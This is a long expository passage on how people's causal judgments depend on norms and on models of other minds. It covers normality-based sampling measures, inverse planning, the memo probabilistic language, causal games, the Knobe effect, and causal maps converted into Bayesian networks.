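Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2015 that a person's causal model contains equations and a ranking of situations by how normal they are. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. On their account, people judge the professor by comparing the actual events with a situation in which only the assistant takes a pen, which is fairly normal because everybody follows the rules. They judge the assistant by comparing the actual events with a situation in which only the professor takes a pen, which is less normal. People consider an action more of a cause when the comparison situation is more normal, so they judge the professor to be more of a cause than the assistant.

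Philosophers have also used normality rankings to decide which "what if" statements are true, and Ibeling and Icard note that the answers can conflict with those of an SCM. Halpern and Hitchcock use their ranking only to determine how much a possibility counts, while the equations still determine what would have happened if the professor had not taken a pen.

A ranking can order the causes within one story, but it can't explain why the professor's rating falls when the department changes its rule. Explaining that requires comparing situations across stories, so each situation needs a number for its normality. Gill and colleagues worked out what the numbers would have to be to fit their results, but left open whether there is any independent reason to expect them.

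### Sampling what might have happened

Icard and colleagues suggest that people judge causes by imagining alternatives at random, and that normal alternatives come to mind more often. Some independent evidence supports this. When people read a story and say how it might have gone differently, they tend to mention events that are common or morally good. They also rate a possibility as more relevant if it follows a rule.

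The proposed procedure for judging the professor works like this:

1. Imagine the professor either taking a pen or not, with the chance of taking one equal to the normality of that act.
2. If the professor takes no pen, test whether the act was necessary. Leave the assistant's act as it was, and check whether the problem disappears.
3. If the professor takes a pen, test whether the act is sufficient. Imagine the assistant taking a pen or not, again according to normality, and check whether the problem occurs.
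4. Repeat, and use the share of tests with a positive result as the strength of the cause.

With many repetitions, the result approaches

κ_P(X, Y) = P(X = 0) P^ν_{X=0}(Y = 0) + P(X = 1) P^σ_{X=1}(Y = 1).

Here X is the cause, Y is the effect, and P(X = 1) is the normality of the cause. P^ν is the chance that the necessity test succeeds, and P^σ is the chance that the sufficiency test does. If an effect E needs both C and A, removing C always prevents it, while adding C produces it only if A also happens. The formula then becomes

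κ_P(C, E) = P(C)P(A) − P(C) + 1.

If the professor's act has normality 0.1 and the assistant's has 0.9, the professor's strength as a cause is 0.09 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.99, and the assistant's is 0.09 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.19. People mostly imagine the professor leaving the pens alone, in which case there is never a shortage. They mostly imagine the assistant taking a pen, but the professor rarely takes one too, so the assistant's act seldom leads to a shortage.

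Some older measures of causal strength fit the pen story less well. Pearl's "probability of necessity and sufficiency", for example, equals P(A) here. The professor scores higher than the assistant, but the professor's score is 0.9 whether or not professors may take pens. Another older measure, P(E | C) − P(E), is the amount by which learning of the cause raises the probability of the effect. It equals (1 − P(C))P(A) here and does fit the story. The professor scores 0.81 and the assistant 0.01, and the professor's score falls to 0.09 if professors may take pens too.

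Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas use sampling in a different way, which Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, explain. In each imagined case, every variable keeps its actual value with some fixed probability, and otherwise people draw a new value according to how normal it is. The strength of a cause is the correlation between cause and effect across these cases. If people draw every value anew, the correlation for two jointly necessary causes is

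√[P(A)(1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A)P(C))].

The table compares both models with people's answers, using a normality of 0.9 for permitted acts and 0.1 for forbidden ones. The ratings are approximate, worked out from the averages and differences that Gill and colleagues report for their five stories.

| Sam's act | Brook's act | Icard and colleagues' measure | Correlation | Rating of Sam as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
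| Forbidden | Permitted | 0.99 | 0.94 | 5.7 |
| Forbidden | Forbidden | 0.91 | 0.30 | 5.3 |
| Permitted | Permitted | 0.91 | 0.69 | 3.4 |
| Permitted | Forbidden | 0.19 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

Both models correctly give the highest score to a lone rule-breaker and the lowest to the person who acted alongside one. The measure also implies that breaking a rule should raise Sam's score more if Brook breaks one too. Gill and colleagues were the first to look for this effect, and they found it. Breaking a rule raised Sam's rating by 2.75 points if Brook's act was forbidden and by 2.30 if it was permitted. The correlation model implies the same pattern only for some values of normality.

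The sizes of the increases fit less well. With these values, the first increase should be nine times the second, but it was only about 20% larger. The two middle rows are a bigger problem for the correlation model. When both acts have the same normality p, the correlation is √[p/(1 + p)], which increases with p. The model therefore predicts higher ratings for two permitted acts than for two forbidden ones, whatever numbers we choose. But people rated Sam almost two points higher when both acts were forbidden. The measure can allow for this if permitted acts have a lower normality, such as 0.5.

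Gill and colleagues also ran an experiment with 3,000 people about parts that work properly or malfunction. In one story, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery at once, and the machine's design determines which wires are supposed to touch the battery. The other effects appeared again, but ratings were almost the same when both parts malfunctioned as when both worked properly. The extra two points may therefore depend on having people to blame.

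### When either cause is enough

The measure takes a different form if either cause alone can produce the effect. Suppose a motion detector goes off when at least one person is in the room, and Billy and Suzy walk in together. Without Billy, Suzy would still have set it off, so the necessity test always fails. If Billy comes in, the detector goes off whatever Suzy does, so the sufficiency test always succeeds. The measure is then P(C), the normality of Billy's act, and Billy should seem less of a cause if he wasn't supposed to be there.

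Icard and colleagues tested this with four stories about rules and four about what usually happens. In every story, Suzy's act was normal. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Billy caused the outcome.

| Kind of norm | The outcome needs | Billy's act was abnormal | Billy's act was normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule (426 people) | Both acts | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| A rule | Either act | 3.25 | 4.18 |
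| What usually happens (370 people) | Both acts | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| What usually happens | Either act | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The effect reversed for both kinds of norm. Blame alone can't easily explain the reversal, because the person who did something wrong got the lower rating. The older measure that fits the pen story, P(E | C) − P(E), can't explain it either. When either act is enough to produce the outcome, this measure equals (1 − P(C))(1 − P(A)), which is higher if Billy's act is abnormal.

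Ranking situations by normality doesn't obviously explain the reversal either. With Suzy in the room, removing Billy changes nothing, so the natural comparison is with an empty room. If Billy was supposed to stay out, an empty room is more normal, and that should make him more of a cause. Icard and colleagues leave open whether another version of the ranking could do better.

The other person's act also matters in the way the measure implies. *Causal superseding*, which Kominsky and colleagues published in 2015, describes how one person's violation of a norm makes another person seem less of a cause. The same group tested this with games of chance. In one, Alex wins if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than a certain number. He gets heads and a 12. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The chance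 of a good enough roll is 1/36 in the first case and 35/36 in the second, so the measure for the coin is 0.51 and 0.99 respectively. If either heads or a good enough roll is enough to win, the measure is 0.5 in both cases, and people's ratings of the coin did not depend on the number he needed.

But the measure doesn't explain the size of the effects. In the rule stories, if d is the difference in normality between Billy's permitted and forbidden acts, breaking the rule should lower his rating in proportion to d when either person's act is enough, and raise it in proportion to d × (1 − P(A)) when both are needed. The predicted rise can't be larger than the predicted fall, yet ratings rose by 2.24 points and fell by only 0.93. This comparison assumes that ratings increase in proportion to the measure, which Icard and colleagues don't claim. Even so, something else could be raising the rating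 of anyone who breaks a rule, which would make the rise larger and the fall smaller.

### Whether the question is about blame

Blame is the obvious candidate to explain why norms affect causal judgments. Mark Alicke argues that people who want to blame somebody exaggerate that person's causal role. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that participants see the causes accurately but think the experimenter is asking who is accountable. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose go further in *Two types of typicality* (2012), arguing that when people say a person "caused" something, they usually mean something closer to being responsible for it.

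These views have different consequences for a modeler. If Alicke is right, blame distorts the person's causal beliefs, and the modeler may want to correct them. If Samland and Waldmann are right, the beliefs need no correction, but the modeler has to ask a clearer question. If Sytsma and colleagues are right, "Who caused it?" is not a question about an SCM.

An experiment in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* supports the idea that participants misunderstand the question. When participants learned about the causes by observing cases one at a time, the norms had no effect on their causal judgments. Gill and colleagues point out another possible reason, which is that people given information in a more quantitative form may treat the task as a mathematical puzzle and stop thinking about causes as they ordinarily would.

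One of Icard and colleagues' stories also suggests that people's wish to praise or blame affects their answers. The story had a good outcome, and breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less than in the other stories where both acts were needed, perhaps because people are reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit. *The good, the bad, and the timely* makes a related distinction between the professor's act breaking a rule and its having a bad effect. The pen story can't show how much each contributes.

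Other results are hard to explain by blame. Nobody blames a wire, but people still rate it as more of a cause if it touches the battery when it isn't supposed to. Norms also affect judgments about what someone will cause in the future, before there is any harm to blame them for. *The role of prescriptive norms and knowledge* (2016) tested five-year-olds and adults to find out whether the effect depends on what people think the agent knew and how much they blame the agent. Children that age already show the effect in a simplified version of the pen story.

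Norms most likely affect causal judgment through both sampling by normality and blame. Sampling by normality explains the reversal and the results for machines, while blame would explain why the effect is larger for people who break rules and why two rule-breakers both get high ratings. Icard and colleagues also allow for more than one process.

### The speaker's values in a reconstructed model

Suppose two people in the department agree on every fact about the pens, but one thinks the pens are for assistants and the other thinks they are for professors. Both people have the same SCM. If their causal judgments follow Icard and colleagues' measure, the first rates the professor at 0.99 and the assistant at 0.19, and the second reverses these ratings. An investigator who reconstructs their models from what they say caused the shortage will wrongly conclude that they disagree about how shortages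 arise.

The reconstructed models would also make false predictions. Stopping either the professor or the assistant would have prevented the shortage. But if the investigator treats 0.19 as the strength of the arrow from the assistant to the problem, the model implies that stopping the assistant would do little good. An AI that used this model to get rid of "the cause" would stop the professor, and so act on the first person's opinion about who should go without a pen. If the AI also learned that opinion separately as one of the person's values, it would count the opinion twice.

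Lara Kirfel and colleagues found in 2021 that people can infer norms from causal statements. But doing so requires knowing how the causes combine. When somebody says that Billy set off the motion detector, a listener can infer that he probably wasn't supposed to be in the room if the detector needs two people to go off, but that he probably was if it needs only one. An investigator who knows neither the mechanism nor the norms therefore can't recover both from the statement.

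The natural repair is to keep the norms separate. The SCM would contain the equations and the person's credences, and a second set of numbers would give the normality of each act, for use only in answering questions about what caused an event. Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story shows why one set of numbers isn't enough. Under the measure, the professor is the stronger cause only if the professor's act is less normal than the assistant's. If an investigator used those numbers as credences, assistants in the model would take pens more often than professors, although participants had just read that assistants never do.

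An investigator can fill in the first layer without using the word "cause" by asking whether there would have been a problem if the professor had not taken a pen, then asking the same about the assistant. The answer to both questions is no, whatever the rules are. The evidence that norms affect counterfactual thinking is about which alternatives people mention and consider relevant, not what they think would follow from an alternative that someone else describes. To test whether the two layers are separate, an investigator could ask people with opposing norms the same fully specified questions and check that their answers agree.

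Asking about combinations of causes may also help. Konuk and colleagues found that people treat several events together as a single candidate cause, and don't just combine their opinions of each event. In the pen story, "the professor and the assistant both took pens" is true in exactly the imagined cases where there is a problem, so its correlation with the problem is 1 under any rule about pens. But the investigator can't learn from this what either act would do by itself.

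The separation is harder to maintain when norms affect which variables the model contains. Gill and colleagues note that the effect also applies to things people fail to do, such as watering plants. Suppose a neighbor promises to water someone's plants but forgets, and the plants die. The owner's model probably has a variable for whether the neighbor watered them, but none for the passers-by who could have done so. If the promise explains this difference, a norm has already shaped the graph. The investigator could add variables for the passers-by, but the graph would then contain variables that the owner's model doesn't.

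An AI still needs to take the norms into account, even when they are kept separate. Some people care about not causing harm themselves, as well as about how much harm there is. If the professor wants never to cause the receptionist trouble, whether taking a pen counts as causing trouble depends partly on who the professor thinks may take one. The SCM alone can't determine that, so an AI looking for a match to "trouble I caused" would also need the second layer.

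## Food trucks and meeting places, where the causes are other people's minds

A model of the missing pens needs a variable for whether the professor took one, but it can leave out the professor's reasons. People usually explain an action by what the person wanted and believed, which they infer from behavior. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied these inferences with animated maps of a campus.

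In one animation, a student leaves the office to get lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appeared on the map, the 16 participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

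### From actions back to beliefs and desires

Baker and colleagues assume that observers have a model of how a mind produces actions:

1. The student sees everything in their line of sight.
2. The student combines this with earlier expectations by Bayes' rule to form a new belief.
3. The student chooses where to go, given this belief, how much they like each kind of food, and a small cost for each step. The probability of an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected value.

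The choice is only approximately rational. With β = 2.5, which fitted people's judgments best, an option worth one unit more than another is about 12 times as likely to be chosen.

The observer then works backward from the action. Let a be the action, d the student's desires, s the situation, v what the student sees, and b₀ and b₁ the student's beliefs before and after seeing it. Then

P(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(v | s) × P(b₀, d, s).

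Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, had called this approach inverse planning.

A simplified version shows why observers have to infer beliefs and desires together. Suppose the student is sure that the far spot contains the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, never makes mistakes, and will always walk further for better food. These three possible beliefs and the six possible rankings of the trucks give 18 combinations. A student who goes around the building must expect to find something better than Korean food. If they had expected the Lebanese truck and preferred it, they would have stayed when they found it, but this student did not stay. The only combination left is that the student expects the Mexican truck and ranks the food Mexican, Korean, Lebanese. If we allow for mistakes and less definite expectations, the other combinations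 become possible but less likely.

An SCM can represent all this, with beliefs and desires as latent variables and a new set of variables for each step. To test whether people need every part of the model, Baker and colleagues compared it with three simpler ones. In a second experiment, participants saw only the student's path and inferred where three food carts were. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments.

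| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rules based only on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The rules about movement predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, so the second column is weak evidence that people reason about minds. The results for the hidden carts are better evidence, because the rules did much worse there even with 48 adjustable weights. Baker and colleagues left out five of the 78 animations in the first experiment because no rational student would have moved the way the student in them did. The results therefore don't show how people interpret behavior that makes no sense to them.

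### Zoe looks for Ali

Unlike a food truck, another person might try to guess where the student will go. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* gives the example of Ali, who goes to a bar after work and likes good bars near his workplace. Zoe wants to meet him but doesn't know which bar he will choose.

Suppose Ali values going to the Tavern at 2 and going to the Cellar at 1. If he chooses each bar with probability proportional to e raised to its value, he goes to the Tavern 73% of the time. Meeting him is worth 10 to Zoe, so she expects a value of 7.3 from the Tavern and 2.7 from the Cellar. If she chooses by the same rule, she goes to the Tavern 99% of the time, and they meet 73% of the time.

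A programmer might try to get this result with an ordinary probabilistic program:

1. Pick a bar for Ali and give the run a weight of e^(its value to Ali).
2. Pick a bar for Zoe and multiply the weight by e^10 if it is the same bar.
3. Divide the total weight of the runs in which they meet by the total weight of all runs.

Since e^10 is about 22,000, the program gives a 99.995% chance that they meet. Zoe goes to the Cellar in 27% of the weighted runs, almost always when Ali is there, as if she knew where he was. The program makes this mistake because it treats Zoe's goal as evidence. Giving extra weight to runs in which they meet has nearly the same effect as learning that they met, and learning an effect makes its causes dependent. The correct program averages over the bars Ali might go to before Zoe chooses.

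*A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced memo, a language for models of this kind. In memo, every choice belongs to a named agent, and the words "thinks", "knows", "observes", "wants" and "chooses" specify what each agent has access to. The bar where Zoe thinks Ali is and the bar where he actually is are separate variables. If a programmer makes Zoe's choice depend directly on something she is unsure of, memo reports an error instead of running the program. The programmer has to use her expected value instead.

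Now suppose Zoe doesn't know whether Ali works at City Hall, near the Tavern, or at the hospital, near the Cellar. She considers both equally likely, and thinks he chooses the bar closer to work 73% of the time. One evening she runs into him at the Tavern, so she now thinks there is a 73% chance that he works at City Hall. That gives a 61% chance that he will be at the Tavern the next day (0.73² + 0.27²), and Zoe goes there with probability 0.89 instead of 0.5.

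According to *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, a single Bayes net can't represent this, because Zoe's choice depends on an inference of her own. A modeler could still work out the 0.89 separately and enter it in the net, or use an equation that carries out Zoe's inference, as the food-truck model does for the student's beliefs. But the graph would then represent the real Ali, not Ali as Zoe imagines him. To find out what she would do if she thought he didn't mind walking, the modeler would have to rewrite the equation or add a variable for that belief. They could then add another for what Zoe thinks Ali thinks about her, and so on without end.

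### A theory of mind as a language

The food-truck model is about one student on one campus, and the bar models are about Ali and Zoe. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* argues that a theory of mind is a programming language, and that thinking about a particular situation means writing a program in it. On this view, a model of one situation is no more a theory of mind than a circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. The sports stories already gave reasons to prefer programs to one fixed graph. The paper adds that the language itself has content, because it rules out programs that contradict the theory, such as one in which Zoe is clairvoyant.

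Different minds could then have different languages. In one well-known task, a child learns that a candy box contains a pencil and has to predict what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. Three-year-olds typically answer "a pencil". A version of memo without "thinks" and "observes" gives the same answer, because it can only connect the friend's belief to what is in the box. This version can still describe somebody who likes different food, which children understand before they understand false beliefs. The agreement is suggestive, but the children's answers were already well known when the researchers chose which words to remove.

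The memo language contains no facts about trucks, walls or bars, so a program has to get them from elsewhere. In one demonstration, the language model DeepSeek v4 writes the program. Travis, who lives in San Diego, buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at one of the University of California's campuses. DeepSeek lists the campuses and estimates how attractive each way of traveling there is. The memo program then infers that Travis probably doesn't think his friend is at Irvine, which is close enough to drive to.

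Mental states are also about something, which is awkward to show in a graph. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of John, whose anger might be rated 6 out of 7. That rating leaves out whom he is angry at and whether his anger will last a moment or a lifetime, which we would need to know to calm him down.

### Graphs with a variable for each decision rule

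Other researchers have kept graphs and added to them. An influence diagram is a graph that contains decisions and utilities alongside ordinary variables. A decision has no equation until an agent picks a decision rule, which specifies what to do given what the agent can observe. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) turn diagrams with several agents into causal games by adding a variable for each decision rule. They draw an arrow between two rules when the best choice of one depends on the other. These arrows can form loops, since two agents' best rules may depend on each other. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses the same construction.

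The extra variables distinguish two interventions that look the same in an SCM. Suppose somebody sends Ali to the Cellar. If Zoe doesn't find out, she still goes to the Tavern 99% of the time, and they meet 1% of the time. If she hears about it before choosing, they almost always meet. In a causal game, the first intervention changes only which bar Ali goes to, while the second changes his decision rule, and Zoe adjusts hers in response.

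Hammond and colleagues give an example in which the difference affects wages and studies. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. It can see only whether the worker went to university.

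In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the firm would reject anybody who did. Neither side could do better by changing only its own rule. If somebody secretly sends every worker to university, they all pay for it and get no job, so the average worker ends up with −1.5. If the firm knows about this in advance, it learns nothing from a degree, so it does best by hiring everyone, and the average worker ends up with 3.5. The model has other equilibria and doesn't determine which one people will reach, so the secret intervention can leave the average worker with anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

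Hammond and colleagues also model a British regulator's proposal to stop insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The regulator expected renewals to become cheaper. In a simplified game with two insurers, renewing costs £244 before the ban and £250 or £288 after it, because the insurers choose new pricing rules. An SCM that held those rules fixed would not predict this increase.

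False beliefs are harder to represent in causal games. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the game's probabilities and payoffs, and they don't work out what happens without this assumption. A student can be unlucky and find the wrong truck, but can't be wrong about how likely each truck was to come. In memo, a modeler can write in a few lines that Zoe thinks Ali cares about price when he really cares about distance. But memo doesn't provide a graph that shows at a glance whose plans depend on whose.

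### Changing one mental state at a time

Many accounts of everyday psychology place intentions between desires and actions. Ong and colleagues write that people think others form intentions to act on their beliefs in order to get what they want. An SCM with a variable for intention must define what happens when that variable is set from outside and the rest of the mind stays the same. For example, the student might intend to eat at the Lebanese truck while still preferring Korean food and knowing that the Korean truck is nearby. It is unclear whether the student would eat there or reconsider soon after setting out.

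The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar difficulty in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you would be paid in the morning and wouldn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. Many people doubt they could win the money honestly, because they know that by the afternoon they would have no reason to drink. If they are right, nobody can set a person's intention to drink without also changing what that person believes or wants.

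Woodward's definition of an intervention makes the problem worse, since it requires the intervention alone to determine the variable. John Campbell objected in 2007 that setting an intention this way would cut it off from the person's own reasons, so it would hardly be that person's intention. Beliefs are also hard to set one at a time, because nobody can make the student believe that the Mexican truck is in the far spot while the student remains certain that it didn't come today. In the food-truck model, the variable is the student's whole set of beliefs, so a modeler can only replace them all at once.

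The closest formal substitute for an intention in a causal game is a decision rule, which describes only what an agent will do. A modeler can make a worker follow the rule "always go to university" without changing what the worker wants, and the mathematics is clear. But a person asked to imagine such a worker may well assume that the worker has started to like studying.

A more natural repair is to model the ways people change each other's minds, such as sending the student a message that the Korean truck has run out of food. People have definite expectations about what messages do, but a message, like a diet, can have side effects, such as making the student suspicious of the sender. Markus Eronen argued in 2020 that interventions in psychology typically change several mental states at once, which makes it hard to discover what any one of them causes.

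### Using one's own mind as the model

Models based on graphs, games and languages all assume that people have some knowledge of how minds work. Philosophers call this view the theory theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed a rival view, simulation theory, in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it further. According to simulation theory, people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's situation and using their own decision-making. To predict what the student will do, an observer pretends to want Mexican food, imagines standing at the office door, and notices what they themselves would decide to do.

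The food-truck results fit both theories. The model that Baker and colleagues tested includes a procedure for planning a route, but observers could either know how other people plan or apply the procedure they use to plan their own routes.

The theories make different predictions when an observer's own state should be irrelevant. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein reported in 2003 that people who had just exercised were more likely to think lost hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger. This is easy to explain if people use their own minds to model the hikers' minds.

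Other evidence favors the theory theory. In Ellen Langer's 1975 experiment, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had been given one wanted $1.96. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that people who only hear about the experiment don't expect this difference, although they should if they simulate the ticket holders. Defenders of simulation reply that the listeners imagine the situation inaccurately. That may be true, but the same reply can explain away almost any failed prediction unless someone specifies in advance what people will imagine wrongly.

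People may well do both. Ong and colleagues report evidence that when people judge someone's emotions, they take that person's perspective and evaluate the event on their behalf, and they represent this evaluation as one step in a causal graph. If an observer simulates the other person at that step, a model of the observer's beliefs about others also needs variables for the observer's own thirst, habits and tastes. Its equation for another person's choice would be the observer's own way of choosing, which the observer may be unable to describe.

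### The chairman who didn't care

Lange and Kording suggest that people model one another's intentions partly in order to give credit and blame. Credit and blame may in turn influence which intentions people see. In 2003, Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a chairman who hears that a new program will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman cares only about the profit and starts the program. Of the people who read this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally.

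The two chairmen have the same desire, take the same action, and know what the side effect will be. An equation that calculates intention from these variables must give the same result for both. To match people's answers, a modeler would have to add an arrow to intention from the badness of the side effect. Since the chairman doesn't care about the side effect, its badness must be a judgment made by the person answering. Two people who disagree about whether the effect is bad could then disagree about whether the chairman caused it intentionally, even if they agree about everything he thought.

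Knobe later suggested that people compare an agent's attitude with the attitude they expect, and that they expect others to be against harm and in favor of help. Suppose attitudes run from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favor), and the chairman's is 0 in both stories. If harm counts as intentional above −0.5 and help only above 0.5, people will call the harm intentional but not the help, although the attitude is the same. The SCM can then keep the evaluation out of the chairman's mind by representing only his attitude there and storing the cut-offs separately, much like the norms in the pen story. The modeler has to find a cut-off for each kind of side effect, and it may differ from person to person.

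Edouard Machery proposed in 2008 that people are responding to costs instead. In one of his stories, Joe orders the largest smoothie and doesn't care that the price has gone up by a dollar. Most people said Joe paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the smoothie came with a free cup that Joe didn't care about, fewer than half said he got the cup intentionally. Nothing immoral happens in either story, but the dollar is a cost to Joe. Harming the environment is not a cost to this chairman, unless people count it as one because they think he ought to care.

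An investigator can try to avoid the word "intentionally" by asking what the chairman wanted, what he knew, and whether he would have started the program without the side effect. These questions correspond more closely to the variables in a graph of beliefs and desires, but people's judgments of the side effect may also influence their answers. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found in 2010 that people agree more strongly that the chairman knew about the side effect when it is harmful.

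## Causal maps drawn from committee records and interviews

The people who judged the chairman were answering a researcher's questions, so the researcher chose what they would talk about. Researchers can avoid this by using what people said for their own purposes. In *Structure of Decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleagues turned documents into cognitive maps, diagrams of the causal claims a person makes about a policy. Axelrod himself studied the Eastern Committee, a group of British ministers and officials who met in 1918 to discuss what Britain should do in Persia.

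Coders split a text into claims, each with a cause, an effect and a link that is positive, negative or neutral. For example, they code "Troops will keep order" as a positive arrow from "troops" to "order". They then connect claims that share a concept to form a map. The book prints its coding rules in full so that others can repeat the work, and it reports satisfactory agreement between coders. It is less clear about how to combine several claims about the same pair of concepts.

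Suppose a committee member says that troops keep order, that they also cause resentment, and that resentment undermines order. We find the sign of a path's effect by multiplying the signs of its links. The direct path from troops to order is positive, and the path through resentment is negative. Because the paths have opposite signs, the total effect is undetermined, and the map doesn't show whether this member thinks troops help overall. When all the paths have the same sign, we can predict that the member will favor policies with a positive total effect on their goals. This rule doesn't rank policies that all have positive total effects, so an appendix adds a procedure for ranking them.

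In another chapter, Matthew Bonham and Michael Shapiro studied the Syrian intervention in Jordan in 1970. Before the intervention, experts had produced a map for a hypothetical crisis, and it was strikingly similar to the map for the real one. This suggests the experts reasoned about the two situations in much the same way, but it is a single case, and similar maps don't show that they foresaw what governments would do.

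Axelrod found almost no loops in the maps. This makes them easier to turn into an SCM, but it may reflect the setting as much as people's beliefs. Someone who argues for a policy reasons from the policy to its results and has little reason to trace effects in the other direction. A committee member may also choose arguments to persuade the others. Causal Map, a site about software for this kind of coding, points out that Axelrod's method records what someone said rather than how the world works.

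Loops are common in studies that look for them. In *Understanding the complex systems driving the perceived obesogenic environment among adults*, people in disadvantaged situations helped draw a diagram of what leads them to eat badly and walk too little. Most of its loops were reinforcing. The participants identified only one balancing loop, in which health problems lead people to get professional advice and change their habits. The researchers noticed another when they revised the paper. They suggest that they may have missed balancing loops because they asked participants for causal stories and did not ask what might limit a problem. The wording of the variables can also make a balancing loop look like a reinforcing one.

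### Weights and repeated updating

In 1986, the engineer Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive maps, which replace the signs with weights from −1 to 1. Every concept also has a value. To run the map, we update all the values together, again and again:

new value = f(sum of weight × current value, over all arrows into the concept).

The function f keeps the values within fixed limits. Suppose the committee member's arrows have these weights, including a new one that completes a loop:

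- troops to order: 0.6
- troops to resentment: 0.5
- resentment to order: −0.4
- order to resentment: −0.3

Let 0 be the normal level of each concept, and let f limit values to the range from −1 to 1. We hold troops at 1 and start the other two concepts at 0.

1. Order becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and resentment becomes 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.5.
2. Order becomes 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and resentment becomes 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32.

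With further steps, order settles at about 0.45 and resentment at about 0.36. So with these weights, troops improve order overall, which the signs alone did not determine.

The map is not an SCM, although holding troops at 1 looks like an intervention. It has no noise distribution, so we can't use it to calculate how likely disorder is, or what would have happened in a particular year without troops. It also has no definite equations, because the modeler chooses f. Many users prefer the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives 0.59 for order and 0.58 for resentment after two steps. The order of events matters because of the loop, but nobody has said whether a step lasts a week or a year. Some arrows may mean only that two things are correlated. A modeler could supply what is missing, and unfold the loop over time as with the dominoes, but the committee member would have contributed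 only the arrows.

### From a map to a Bayesian network

Sucheta Nadkarni and Prakash Shenoy developed a way to fill these gaps by going back to the person. They introduced the idea in *A Bayesian network approach to making inferences in causal maps* and set out a full procedure in *A Causal Mapping Approach to Constructing Bayesian Networks* (2004). It has four steps:

1. Interview an expert, starting with a broad question and following up on whatever the expert mentions.
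2. Find the causal claims in the transcript by looking for words such as "because" and "leads to", group the expert's phrases under common names, and draw the map.
3. Correct the map with the expert's help.
4. Define the possible values of each variable and ask for the probabilities.

The third step is necessary because a missing arrow in a Bayesian network indicates independence, while in a map made from an interview it may mean only that the topic never came up. In one of Nadkarni and Shenoy's examples, a student is deciding whether to buy a used Honda. The student's first map had no arrow from mileage to performance, but after seeing the map, the student added that arrow and two others. Without them, a network would have treated mileage as irrelevant to how well the car runs.

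Arrows can also point the wrong way. If a buyer says, "There's a dent, so the car has been in an accident," a coder who looks for the word "so" may draw an arrow from the dent to the accident, even though the buyer was reasoning from effect to cause. In an SCM with this arrow, repairing the dent would make it less likely that the car had ever been in an accident.

The main case in the 2004 paper is a consultant who advised an airline on whether to build its own online ticketing system or use an outside provider's. After a two-hour interview, the map had 23 concepts. The researchers then gave her a questionnaire about pairs of concepts.

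| What changed | Example | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|
| New links | Five, along with a new variable for whether building in-house was feasible | The consultant, when asked about pairs |
| Direct links that became indirect | The business domain affects the decision through cost and attitudes to risk | The consultant, when asked about pairs |
| A reversed arrow | Staff skills affect labor costs, not the other way around | The consultant, when asked about pairs |
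| Two loops removed | One was between the decision and the value it would add | An instruction to consider only the time before the decision |
| Values for each variable | High or low | The researchers, using her definitions |
| Probabilities | Ratings from 0 to 10 | The consultant |

The researchers supplied the time limit and the form of the variables, and their questionnaire prompted the other structural changes. The time limit also removed something the consultant had said. If she believed that the system's expected value would affect the decision and that the decision would affect the system's actual value, a model with a separate variable for each value could have kept both beliefs.

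In one scenario, the finished network raised the probability of building in-house from 0.49 to 0.54. Nadkarni and Shenoy checked the network's recommendations with the consultant, who approved them. Her approval is some evidence that they had understood her, but predicting her advice on a new case before asking for it would be a stricter test.

### Asking for the probabilities

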